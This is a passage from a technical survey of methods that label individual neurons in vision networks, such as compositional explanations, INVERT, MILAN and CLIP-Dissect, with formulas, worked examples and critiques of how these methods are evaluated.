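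To check whether the formulas made sense, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. Of the 88, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Ten detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had a visual theme that the words don't express. Mu and Andreas concluded that one of these, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The formula correctly lists where rails occur in the dataset, but nobody could use it to predict how the neuron responds to a prison cell. A person still has to look at the pictures to find the theme, and the 31% includes any neuron whose theme Mu and Andreas missed.

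A stronger test is to use a formula to predict how the network will classify a new picture. The formula for one neuron that contributes to the answer "clean room" includes ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room", which would be hard to guess without the formula. Mu and Andreas selected their examples, however, and some depend on the size and position of the pasted object.

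Even a correct logical formula doesn't show how strongly the neuron responds to each concept. The formula "sink OR bathtub" treats the two alike even if the neuron responds twice as strongly to sinks, which is why later methods use weighted sums of concepts.

### Labels for weaker activations

Formulas like these describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. Clustered Compositional Explanations instead divides all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges using k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar values, then searches for a three-concept formula for each range.

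The original search took over an hour per neuron, so running it five times was impractical. The new version uses the sizes and bounding boxes of the concepts to calculate the highest IoU that a formula could reach, and skips the formula if this is below what it has already found. It computes the exact IoU for about 130 formulas per neuron instead of almost 40,000 and finishes in under two minutes. It still finds the best formula that beam search can reach.

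In the last layer of a scene ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest activation range and 0.09 in the highest. The lowest range scores higher because it covers much of every picture and so overlaps well with common colours, not because formulas describe a neuron's weakest activations best. Its labels are mostly formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fit almost every picture, and the same few recur across neurons. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* also ran the search on untrained networks, whose activations carry no learned meaning, and got this kind of label in all five ranges, so the search returns these formulas when there is nothing to find. In the trained network, they made up 93% of the labels in the lowest range, 37% in the second and 1% or less in the other three.

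Whether a label is specific depends on how close the activation is to zero. A DenseNet-161 layer without ReLU can output negative numbers, so its near-zero activations fall in the middle of the range. There, 95% of the labels were fallback formulas, compared with 5% at each end. Strongly negative activations therefore had specific labels too, although a neuron's exemplars never include them.

In the ResNet, the labels became more specific as the activations grew stronger. One neuron responds to streets in general at lower activations and to streets in particular settings at higher ones. The weaker activations also tend to lie around the object that causes the stronger ones. Enlarging the activation maps may partly explain this, because interpolation surrounds every peak with intermediate values.

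Many more neurons also count as polysemantic when all five ranges are considered. In a manual inspection of 128 neurons, about 85% had unrelated concepts among their labels, compared with the 31% Mu and Andreas found using only the highest activations. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The standard is stricter, since one unrelated label in five is enough to make a neuron count as polysemantic, and the paper acknowledges that the judgement is subjective.

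### How often beam search misses the best formula

In the invented example above, beam search missed the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, first posted in November 2025, measured how often this happens with real neurons. Their algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that each unfinished formula could reach as it grows. It extends the most promising formulas first and discards any whose upper limit is below an IoU that another formula is certain to reach. When no formulas are left to extend, the best one found is guaranteed to be optimal.

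The limits are tight because La Rosa and Gilpin separate pixels with one annotation from pixels with several. If a pixel is annotated only as "dog", the effect of every operator on it is certain, since OR keeps it and AND with any other concept removes it. Only pixels with several annotations require an estimate.

With Broden, whose concepts often overlap, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. In most of these cases, the two formulas used different concepts, often joined by AND or AND NOT, as in "animal AND white". But the best formulas raised the average IoU for these neurons only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet, which is right at Network Dissection's cutoff.

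When two formulas have nearly the same IoU, the difference is weak evidence for preferring one. The best formula is also only the best for one dataset, one threshold and formulas of three concepts. A better search finds the formula that most closely fits those images, including their accidental features.

The comparison revealed a fault in the formulas from beam search. One of them was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so there is no evidence for this exception. The new algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but limits the exception to flowers, for which there are supporting images.

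Obtaining the guarantee takes about 96 minutes per neuron on Broden, roughly as long as the original beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin also used their limits to speed up beam search, cutting its time to about two minutes.

### Outlines for any list of words

The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 could mark only the concepts it was trained on. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced it with CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary model that assigns each pixel a word from a list the user supplies. The user can supply several lists, for example of species, colours and body parts, so that one pixel can be labelled "sparrow", "brown" and "wing". The search for formulas then runs as before, with five activation ranges.

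La Rosa and Gilpin first tried this on ADE20K, which has human outlines. For the strongest activations of a scene network, the average IoU was 0.079 with the segmentation model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. Each method was scored against its own outlines, so the higher score doesn't show that the new labels are better. For those activations, the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were harmless, as when "CD player" became "video player", but the segmentation model also mistook upright tanks for arcade machines.

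The method is most useful where nobody has drawn suitable outlines. La Rosa and Gilpin compared three sources of labels for a network that identifies bird species: CAT-Seg on bird photographs, a model with a fixed vocabulary on the same photographs, and the human outlines of ADE20K, which mostly shows rooms and streets. The ADE20K outlines produced labels such as "pool table" for neurons in the bird classifier, in one case with an IoU of 0.328. That is higher than the IoU of any of the thirty Network Dissection examples of 2017, so a label can score highly even when the probing set is unsuitable.

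One hundred people also rated the formulas from 1 to 5. For the bird network, the fixed-vocabulary model scored highest on whether its concepts appeared in the active regions, with 3.83 against 3.32 for CAT-Seg. But it scored 2.59 on whether the concepts were useful for the task, while CAT-Seg scored 4.30. The fixed-vocabulary model's labels were often just "bird" or "animal", which apply to every image the network is given and so don't explain how it distinguishes species.

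Users still have to think of the right concepts to list. One neuron in the scene network seemed to respond to shop windows, which weren't on the list of concepts. When La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and "window shop", the search included the new concepts in the formula and the IoU went up.

### INVERT: formulas without outlines

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, removed the outlines. Their method, INVERT, only needs to know which concepts apply to each image as a whole. It reduces a neuron's activation map to one number, usually the average, so it also works for neurons that have no map. It builds formulas by beam search, as Mu and Andreas do, but scores them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *f*(*x*) is the neuron's activation for image *x*, and *c*(*x*) is 1 when the formula applies to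 the image and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}(f,c) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (x, y) \text{ with } c(x)=0,\ c(y)=1 \text{ and } f(x)<f(y)}{\text{number of pairs } (x, y) \text{ with } c(x)=0 \text{ and } c(y)=1}$$

The score is the probability that a random image that fits the formula activates the neuron more than a random image that doesn't. A perfect label scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The score requires no activation threshold and uses every image.

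AUC's weakness is that it favours narrow labels. Suppose a neuron ranks 500 photographs of trucks, 50 of each of ten kinds, in random order above 49,500 other pictures. A formula that names all ten kinds has an AUC of 1. A label that names only one kind still scores over 0.995, because only 450 of the 49,950 pictures outside that kind are other trucks. Its IoU would be 0.1, with the 500 trucks as the active set.

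Bykov and colleagues also found that a single class usually had the highest AUC for real neurons, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories such as "truck". INVERT therefore lets the user set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. For one ResNet-18 neuron, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covers 0.3% of the images, with an AUC of 0.96. A broader formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars covers 1.6%, with an AUC of 0.82. The choice between these labels depends on the user's minimum, because INVERT doesn't determine which is right.

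INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the concept had no connection with the neuron. This is a sensible response to the very low scores in Network Dissection, but the test assumes that the concept was chosen beforehand, while INVERT picks the best of 1,473. For a neuron with random activations, about 74 of these concepts would pass the usual 0.05 level by chance.

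Bykov and colleagues tested the labels on output neurons, whose correct label is the class they stand for. INVERT found the correct label for 73.2% of the output neurons in a ResNet-18 and 86.9% in a DenseNet-161, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection in both. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because it had to work with rectangular boxes instead of outlines and with neurons that output a single number. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, Network Dissection labelled 95% of the neurons correctly in both, and INVERT labelled 95% and 99% correctly. The task is also easier than labelling neurons inside a network, because the correct answer is always among the candidate labels. In *CoSy*, a later comparison, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) also score labels by AUC, and they warn that this may favour INVERT.

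In another test, Bykov and colleagues used the labels to build a boathouse detector. They chose the neurons that best matched "boat", "house" and "lakeside" on ImageNet and used the lowest of the three rescaled activations as the detector's output. On Places365, the detector recognised boathouses better than any of the three neurons alone, so the labels remained useful on different photographs.

Without outlines, INVERT can't use location to tell apart things that appear together. If lamps and bedrooms always appear together in a dataset, "lamp" and "bedroom" apply to the same images and get the same score. Outlines would separate them. But doing without outlines makes it easy to add a concept. INVERT had labelled one ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues made 100 new images by printing Chinese or Latin text over ImageNet photographs, and the label changed to "Chinese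 text", with an AUC of 0.99. They tried this because earlier research had found that ImageNet networks respond to Chinese watermarks; otherwise the neuron would have kept its first label.

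## MILAN, 2022: writing descriptions with a trained captioning model

Every method described so far builds its labels from a list of concepts, which is why Mu and Andreas's method labelled the detector of vertical rails "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which doesn't use such a list. It takes a neuron's exemplars and writes a description word by word, as a captioning program does for a photograph.

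MILAN's descriptions can mention shapes, positions and relations between things. Published examples include "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" and "splashes of water". The drawback is that a second neural network writes them, and there is no record of why it produced a given description. With Network Dissection, a reader who doubts a label can look up the outlines used to score it.

### Sixty thousand descriptions from crowd workers

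A captioning model needs examples to learn from. Existing caption datasets describe the whole scene in one picture, whereas a neuron's description has to cover what certain regions of many pictures have in common. Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, using neurons from seven networks:

| Network | Task | Training images | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying images | ImageNet | 1,152 |
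| AlexNet | Classifying images | Places365 | 1,376 |
| ResNet-152 | Classifying images | ImageNet | 3,904 |
| ResNet-152 | Classifying images | Places365 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | ImageNet | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | Places365 | 4,992 |
| DINO | Learning features without labels | ImageNet | 1,200 |

DINO is a vision transformer, a design that cuts the picture into patches and processes them together instead of sliding filters over it. The other six are convolutional. The total is 20,272 neurons. (On their project page, Hernandez and colleagues give 17,000 neurons but nearly 60,000 descriptions, and at three descriptions per neuron the second figure fits the larger count.)

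For each neuron, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the regions where its activation was in the top 1% highlighted. Each worker summarised everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence. Workers were told that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. They first had to pass a short test, in which they chose the best description for two neurons from another network. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned eight cents for it.

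The workers could describe things that aren't in any list of objects. For example, all three descriptions of one ResNet neuron are about pairs, such as "two of the same object next to each other". For another neuron, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These may all be reasonable summaries of the same 15 images, but they would lead to different predictions about which other images activate the neuron.

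The wording also varied with depth, as Network Dissection's labels had. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, adjectives made up 27% of the words for the first layer and 18% for the fifth. The pattern was reversed in BigGAN, which generates an image from an abstract code, because its last layers are closest to the image.

### The weighted mutual-information score

Let *E* be a neuron's set of exemplars and *d* a description. MILAN uses two probabilities. The first, *p*(*d* | *E*), is the probability that a person who sees these exemplars would write *d*. The second, *p*(*d*), is the probability that a person would write *d* for a neuron in general. Choosing the description with the highest *p*(*d* | *E*) is ordinary captioning, and it favours safe phrases such as "animals", which people write about many neurons. MILAN therefore starts from the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures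 how much more probable the description becomes once the exemplars are known:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d) = \log \frac{p(E \mid d)}{p(E)}$$

The second equality follows from Bayes' rule. Since *p*(*E*) is the same for every description, the description with the highest PMI is the one that makes these exemplars most probable. "Animals" would fit the exemplar sets of many neurons, so it makes any one of those sets only a little more probable.

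On its own, PMI tends to produce disfluent text. Subtracting log *p*(*d*) rewards a description for being improbable, and a string can be improbable because it is specific or because nobody would write it. Common function words such as "the" make a description more probable in general, so PMI discourages them. Hernandez and colleagues reduce this effect with a weight λ, which they set to 0.2:

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

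The score reduces to ordinary captioning when λ = 0 and to PMI when λ = 1. It equals (1 − λ) log *p*(*d* | *E*) + λ pmi(*d*; *E*), so at λ = 0.2 the captioner's log-probability gets four fifths of the weight.

Here is an invented example, using natural logarithms, for a neuron whose exemplars show grass beside animals:

| Description | *p*(*d* given *E*) | *p*(*d*) | PMI | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
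| animals | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.69 | −2.44 |
| grass near animals | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 5.70 | −1.66 |
| grass animals | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 6.91 | −5.99 |

The captioner alone would return "animals", since 0.04 is more than 0.03. Plain PMI would return the garbled "grass animals", which is very improbable even given the exemplars, but a thousand times more probable than it is in general. The weighted score returns "grass near animals", which in this example scores higher than "animals" for any λ above about 0.054.

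### The models that estimate the two probabilities

MILAN estimates each of these probabilities with a model trained on MILANNOTATIONS. For *p*(*d* | *E*), Hernandez and colleagues adapted Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model that describes single photographs. A ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet processes each of the 15 exemplars. At five depths in this network, MILAN shrinks the exemplar's mask to the size of the activation maps, multiplies each map by the mask and sums the result, which gives one number per channel. The numbers from all five depths form one vector per exemplar, so the vector carries information about colours and textures as well as objects and scenes.

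An LSTM decoder then writes the description. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Before each word, the decoder weights the 15 vectors and combines them, so it can draw on some exemplars more than others. Each description is at most 15 words long. For *p*(*d*), MILAN uses a second LSTM trained only on the text of the annotations.

There are infinitely many possible descriptions, so MILAN runs beam search on the captioner, adding one word per step, and ranks the final 50 descriptions by the weighted score. The weighting can therefore promote a specific description only if the captioner already assigns it a fairly high probability.

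MILAN estimates what a person would write about the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly, which covers only part of what the neuron responds to. Hernandez and colleagues introduce the method with a neuron that activates on grass near animals but not on grass without animals. The exemplars can't show that the neuron stays inactive on grass without animals, because they all activate it. *p*(*d*) can't show this either, because it only reflects how people describe other neurons.

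Hernandez and colleagues accept this limit and call the descriptions "partial" and potentially noisy. It also applies to any test that compares the descriptions with what people wrote about the same 15 images. Oikarinen and colleagues later examined 18 ways of scoring labels, and evaluation on highly activating inputs alone was among those that failed their checks.

### Agreement with human descriptions

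To compare MILAN's descriptions with the workers', Hernandez and colleagues needed a score that recognises paraphrases. They used BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed for machine translation and image captions. Older scores count shared words, so given the reference "people like foreign cars", they rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

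BERTScore splits both sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it, and the score compares these vectors by cosine similarity. Let *u*₁, …, *u*ₘ be the vectors for the tokens of the human sentence and *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ those for the generated one. Each token is paired with the most similar token in the other sentence, and the similarities are averaged:

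$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, *R*, measures how well the generated sentence covers the human one, and precision, *P*, measures how much of the generated sentence has a counterpart in the human one. *F* combines the two.

For each of four networks, Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on the other six and then had it describe the neurons of the one left out. The last column below is the average agreement between workers who described the same neuron.

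| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN | Between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN comes first on all four, and the weighted score improves on the captioner alone by between 0.01 and 0.08. A score of 0.35 is much harder to interpret, because Hernandez and colleagues don't state which version of the score they used. Unrelated sentences get high raw scores, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (*F* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average for a million pairs of random sentences. If *b* were 0.80, for instance, a raw score of 0.86 would become 0.30. Scores as low as 0.01 suggest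 that Hernandez and colleagues used the rescaled version, which would put MILAN about a third of the way from the level of unrelated sentences (0) to a perfect match (1).

The two older methods were also at a disadvantage. A one-word label can't cover all the words in a human sentence, which lowers its recall. A formula contains connectives and extra concepts that have no counterpart in the sentence, which lowers its precision. The formula for the rail detector, for example, would score badly against "vertical rails". Compositional Explanations also had a smaller vocabulary, because it used ADE20K's human-drawn outlines, while Network Dissection used several segmentation models (though without the texture labels). MILAN was trained on thousands of sentences written by workers following the same instructions, so it had an advantage in style as well as content.

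In the last column, MILAN's descriptions agree with the workers' more than the workers' agree with one another, and even Network Dissection's single words do about as well as a second person's sentence. MILAN probably scores higher because a model trained on many descriptions learns the typical one, which tends to be closer to each worker's sentence than another worker's idiosyncratic sentence is. It's unlikely that MILAN interprets the exemplars better than people do. Part of the difference may also come from how the three human descriptions enter the score, which Hernandez and colleagues don't specify.

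In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave the same label, "depictions", to 103 neurons from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They chose neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. The label got a BERTScore of 0.854, apparently on the raw scale, compared with 0.847 for MILAN and 0.848 between the workers. It also scored higher than MILAN and the two newer methods in the test on two other measures of text similarity.

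Bai and colleagues conclude that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy to serve as the correct answer when comparing methods. They were promoting their own method, which crowd workers later preferred to MILAN, and the differences on 103 neurons are small. But a label that carries no information shouldn't score higher at all, and Hernandez and colleagues did not include a constant label among their baselines. The best evidence for MILAN is that it scores higher than the captioner alone. Subtracting log *p*(*d*) penalises generic descriptions, so it should have lowered the score if the score rewarded only vagueness.

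### New networks and typical mistakes

MILAN is only useful if it works on networks that nobody has annotated. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also trained it on one kind of network and tested it on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | Networks trained on Places365 | 0.30 |
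| Networks trained on Places365 | Networks trained on ImageNet | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

When MILAN was trained on 90% of a network's neurons and tested on the rest, scores ranged from 0.28 for the ResNet trained on Places365 to 0.52 for the BigGAN trained on the same images. Annotations from the same network mattered most for BigGAN, whose scores of 0.49 and 0.52 dropped to 0.34 when MILAN learned only from classifiers. For the ResNet trained on Places365, annotations from the other six networks worked slightly better than the network's own (0.31 against 0.28), probably because there were over four times as many of them. The transfer to the vision transformer is encouraging because its design is very different, although it was also trained on ImageNet photographs, like three of the six networks MILAN learned from.

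Hernandez and colleagues describe these tests as a sanity check and rest the case for MILAN's usefulness on applications, in which they used the descriptions to choose neurons to inspect or switch off. They also document three kinds of failure:

- MILAN can give an unfamiliar thing the wrong name. A worker described one AlexNet neuron as responding to "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". MILAN took the brass instruments for food and wrote "noodle dishes".
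- It can retreat to a vague phrase. For a BigGAN neuron that a worker described as "sea life", it wrote "similar color patterns".
- It can describe the surroundings of the highlighted region. The regions of one DINO neuron showed "the crowd", and MILAN wrote "athletes". The design of the captioner makes this possible, because deep in a convolutional network even the numbers inside the mask depend on a wide area around it.

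Of these, the vague phrase is the hardest to notice, since "similar color patterns" is probably true of the exemplars.

MILAN also misdescribes some neurons that respond to several things. For a neuron that detects dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes. When it does list several things, it can repeat itself, as in "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", which stops there because the decoder reached its limit. In another randomly chosen example, a worker wrote "horizontal lines" and MILAN wrote "diagonal lines". BERTScore would probably give this pair a high score because the words are so similar, although the two descriptions fit different images.

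MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the workers', and use about 1,000 different words, compared with the workers' 4,600. Each added word multiplies *p*(*d* | *E*) by a number below 1, so the captioner favours short descriptions, and a λ of 0.2 only partly offsets this.

### DeViL and MAMI

Two later projects trained different models on MILANNOTATIONS. *DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) replaced MILAN's small decoder with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. It left the language model's weights unchanged and trained only a translation network, which turns a vision network's features into ten vectors. The language model then generates the description as a continuation of these vectors, as if they were the start of a text.

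DeViL is mainly meant to describe what a layer encodes at one position in one picture. It learns from three million photographs whose captions describe only the whole picture, so positions and whole layers are randomly left out during training to teach the translation network to work with partial information. To describe neurons, Dani and colleagues trained the model on MILANNOTATIONS and pooled the features of each neuron's 15 masked images.

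DeViL's average BERTScore was 0.382 across the thirteen tests that Hernandez and colleagues ran within and between networks, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. Dani and colleagues acknowledge that the margins are small. ClipCap, a general captioning model that they trained on the same annotations, scored 0.381, so features designed for inspecting layers added almost nothing on this measure. On CIDEr, which compares words and phrases directly and gives more weight to rare ones, DeViL scored 33.7 and ClipCap 25.1. DeViL writes the most probable next word each time and doesn't subtract log *p*(*d*), so a stronger captioner can apparently match the human descriptions as well as MILAN does without the mutual-information score. These results don't show whether its descriptions are equally specific.

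*MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt to improve MILAN on long annotations, some of which run to 47 words. It changes how the decoder weighs the exemplars before generating each word. MILAN uses one formula for this, while MAMI adds the results of three. In one example, the human description of a neuron lists the tops of buildings, the middle of a pizza and several other things. MILAN generated "roofs and roofs" for this neuron, and MAMI generated "pizza and roofs".

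MAMI was trained only on the annotations for the three networks that had learned from Places365, because the ImageNet annotations could not be obtained. On the three networks combined, MAMI's BERTScore was 0.481, compared with 0.473 for a version of MILAN retrained on the same data. On each network separately, at least one version with a single formula did better than MAMI.

The 0.008 improvement is also small compared with how much the score varies between experiments. Hernandez and colleagues reported 0.47 for MILAN on AlexNet's neurons, while Fauzulhaq and colleagues got 0.40 after retraining the model with different settings and a different split between training and test neurons. That 0.07 difference is more than eight times the improvement.

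## CLIP-Dissect, 2022 to 2023: labels without annotated images

MILAN learned to describe neurons from about 60,000 sentences that crowd workers had written for the purpose. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without such annotations by using CLIP to judge which words fit which pictures. The human input comes instead from the captions of the internet images that CLIP learned from. Oikarinen and Weng first described the method in a workshop paper and presented the full version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

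CLIP-Dissect chooses its labels from a list, as Network Dissection does, but the list no longer has to come from the same annotated dataset as the pictures. The pictures (the probing set) can be any collection, with or without labels, and the list (the concept set) can be any text file. In most of their experiments, Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as the concept set.

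### From pictures and words to a label

The method starts with a network, *N* probing images *x*₁, …, *x*_N and *M* words or phrases *t*₁, …, *t*_M. It has three steps.

First, CLIP's image encoder turns each image into a vector *I*ᵢ, and its text encoder turns each word into a vector *T*ⱼ. The program scales all the vectors to length 1 and fills a matrix *P* with one row per image and one column per word:

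$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

Each entry is the cosine similarity between an image and a word, so a column shows how strongly CLIP associates one word with each image.

Next, the program runs the same images through the network under study. For a neuron *k* that outputs a map, it averages the map to get one activation per image. This gives a list *q*ₖ of *N* numbers.

Finally, the program compares *q*ₖ with every column of *P*, and the word whose column matches best becomes the neuron's label.

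Here is an invented example with four images and three words:

| Image | Neuron's mean activation | "bus" | "street" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus on a road | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Red bus at a stop | 2.7 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Empty street | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.0 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The "bus" column is high for the two images that activate the neuron and low for the other two, so the label is "bus". The "street" column is fairly high for both bus images but highest for the empty street, which hardly activates the neuron.

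The method is fast because each image passes through each network only once, and the rest is arithmetic on stored numbers. Oikarinen and Weng labelled all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds. On the same graphics card, MILAN took 55 and a half minutes, Network Dissection over four hours and Compositional Explanations well over 14 hours. The method also works on vision transformers, since it needs only one number per neuron and image.

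### Four ways to match a neuron with a word

Oikarinen and Weng tried four similarity functions for the last step, and the choice turned out to matter a great deal.

Cosine similarity is the simplest. It treats the neuron's activations and the word's column *P*_m as two vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \frac{P_m \cdot q_k}{\lVert P_m \rVert \, \lVert q_k \rVert}$$

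In the example, "bus" scores 0.89, "street" 0.77 and "dog" 0.55. With real neurons, this function does badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that don't activate the neuron strongly. If a neuron is inactive on most of the probing images, those images add nothing to the numerator but still add to the length of the word's column in the denominator.

Rank reorder checks whether the word puts the images in the same order as the neuron does. It takes the neuron's activations and hands them out again in the order of the word's column, so that the image with the highest CLIP similarity gets the largest activation. If *q*′ₖ is the reordered list, then

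$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k) = -\lVert q'_k - q_k \rVert_p$$

Oikarinen and Weng set *p* = 3, which means cubing the size of each difference, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. They used only the 5% of images that activate the neuron most. With all four images in the example, "bus" swaps only the activations of the two buses and scores −0.50. "Street" gives the largest activation to the empty street and scores −3.65, and "dog" scores −4.47.

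The third function is the weighted mutual information (WPMI) that MILAN also uses. MILAN trains two models to estimate the probabilities in it, whereas CLIP-Dissect computes them from *P*. The probability that word *t*_m describes image *xᵢ* is

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{aP_{im}}}{\sum_j e^{aP_{ij}}}$$

where the constant *a* controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best-matching words. Let *B*ₖ be the neuron's exemplars, in this case its top 28 images. The probability that *t*_m describes all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, so

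$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t_m, q_k) = \sum_{x_i \in B_k} \log p(t_m \mid x_i) - \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

The denominator of *p*(*t*_m | *xᵢ*) is the same for every word, so the sum ranks words by their average cosine similarity to the exemplars, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does with its clusters. The second term penalises generic words, as in MILAN. To estimate *p*(*t*_m) in this term, the program averages how well the word fits the exemplars of every neuron in the layer. A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the other neurons in its layer. If most of them respond to animals, the word "animal" has little advantage over other words as a label for any of them.

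### SoftWPMI and the odd image out

WPMI needs a fixed number of exemplars, but the number of images that belong to a neuron's concept is unknown. The fourth function, SoftWPMI, instead gives each image *xᵢ* a probability *wᵢ* of belonging to the exemplar set.

To derive the formula, let *Xᵢ* be 1 if the image belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the word describes the whole set is then a product over all the probing images:

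$$p(t_m \mid B_k) = \prod_i p(t_m \mid x_i)^{X_i}$$

An image that doesn't belong contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect. Since *Xᵢ* is 1 with probability *wᵢ*, the expected value of each factor is

$$w_i \, p(t_m \mid x_i) + (1 - w_i)$$

If the *Xᵢ* are independent of one another, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}[p(t_m \mid B_k)] = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 - w_i + w_i \, p(t_m \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

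SoftWPMI is this sum minus λ log *p*(*t*_m), with *p*(*t*_m) again averaged over the neurons in the layer. Oikarinen and Weng got the best results when they based *wᵢ* on rank, so that *wᵢ* falls linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is 0 for all others. They set *a* = 10 and λ = 1.

These weights limit how much any one image can lower a word's score. Suppose that CLIP gives the word a probability of 0 for the top image. The term for that image is log(1 − 0.998) = log 0.002, or about −6.2. For the hundredth image, it is log(1 − 0.97) = log 0.03, or about −3.5. In plain WPMI, the corresponding term is log 0, which is minus infinity. (The published *CLIP-Dissect* code adds 0.0000001 to every probability before taking the logarithm, so the actual minimum is about −16.1.)

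For example, suppose that "bus" has a probability of 0.5 for 99 of a neuron's top 100 images, but that the top image shows something else and gives it a probability of one in a million. "Vehicle" has a probability of 0.45 for all 100. If both functions use these 100 images, the first terms of the scores are:

| Function | "bus" | "vehicle" | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPMI | −82.4 | −79.9 | vehicle |
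| SoftWPMI | −73.3 | −77.9 | bus |

The odd image costs "bus" 13.8 points in WPMI, enough to lose to the vaguer word. In SoftWPMI, it costs only 6.2.

With 20,000 words to choose from, real probabilities are much lower than in this example. At *a* = 10, a word whose cosine similarity to an image is 0.1 above that of every other word has a probability of only about 0.00014. When *p* is that small,

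$$\log(1 - w + wp) \approx \log(1 - w) + \frac{w}{1-w}\,p$$

Every term then stays close to its minimum, and the score is mostly the sum of small gains from images that fit the label, while the others add no gain. The multiplier *w*/(1 − *w*) is 499 for the top image and about 32 for the hundredth, so the ten strongest images carry about a third of the total weight. One odd image can't rule out a good label, but a few very strong matches near the top can determine which label is chosen.

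### The test on output neurons

Nobody knows the correct label for most hidden neurons, so researchers often test their methods on output neurons, as Bykov and colleagues did with INVERT.

Oikarinen and Weng ran this test on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When the concept set consisted of the 1,000 class names, they could count how often each similarity function picked exactly the right one:

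| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 as probing set | Broden | ImageNet validation images | ImageNet and Broden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
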